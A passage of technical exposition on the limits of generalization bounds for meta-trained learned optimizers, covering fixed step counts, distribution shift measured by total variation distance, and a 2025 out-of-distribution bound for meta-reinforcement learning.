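Sucker and colleagues extend this to losses with no upper limit. Their bounds were well above the losses they measured, but low enough to guarantee that the learned optimizer would beat a standard algorithm on quadratic, image-processing and sparse-regression problems. For training a small neural network, the bound guaranteed only about the same average performance as Adam. The guarantee covers the average over $Q$, but the plotted results come from the single most probable rule.

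The guarantee covers only the loss after a specified number of steps. In experiments on the quadratic problems, the researchers meta-trained the optimizer for runs of about 350 steps and found that it usually kept working until it converged, which the theorem doesn't imply. They also report that meta-training with a fixed starting point and run length led to overfitting, so they randomized the length. A bound for 3,000 steps would require running the optimizer for that long on the sampled tasks and recalculating the terms.

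The guarantee also doesn't cover a changed task distribution, because the proof assumes that the sampled and new tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, changing the distribution can raise the expected loss by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. With a distance of 0.3, the limit in the example rises from 0.263 to 0.563. If the new tasks never occur in the old distribution, the distance is 1, and the limit is useless because it exceeds the maximum loss. Sampling more tasks from the old distribution doesn't help, because it only reduces the margin of 0.063.

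*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives separate bounds for cases where the training and test distributions differ. In reinforcement learning, the data distribution also changes with the rule, because the agent's behaviour determines what data it collects. Calculating a number from such a bound requires knowing or assuming how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. Nobody can measure that difference in advance for a rule meta-trained on grid worlds and meant for problems that haven't been specified yet.
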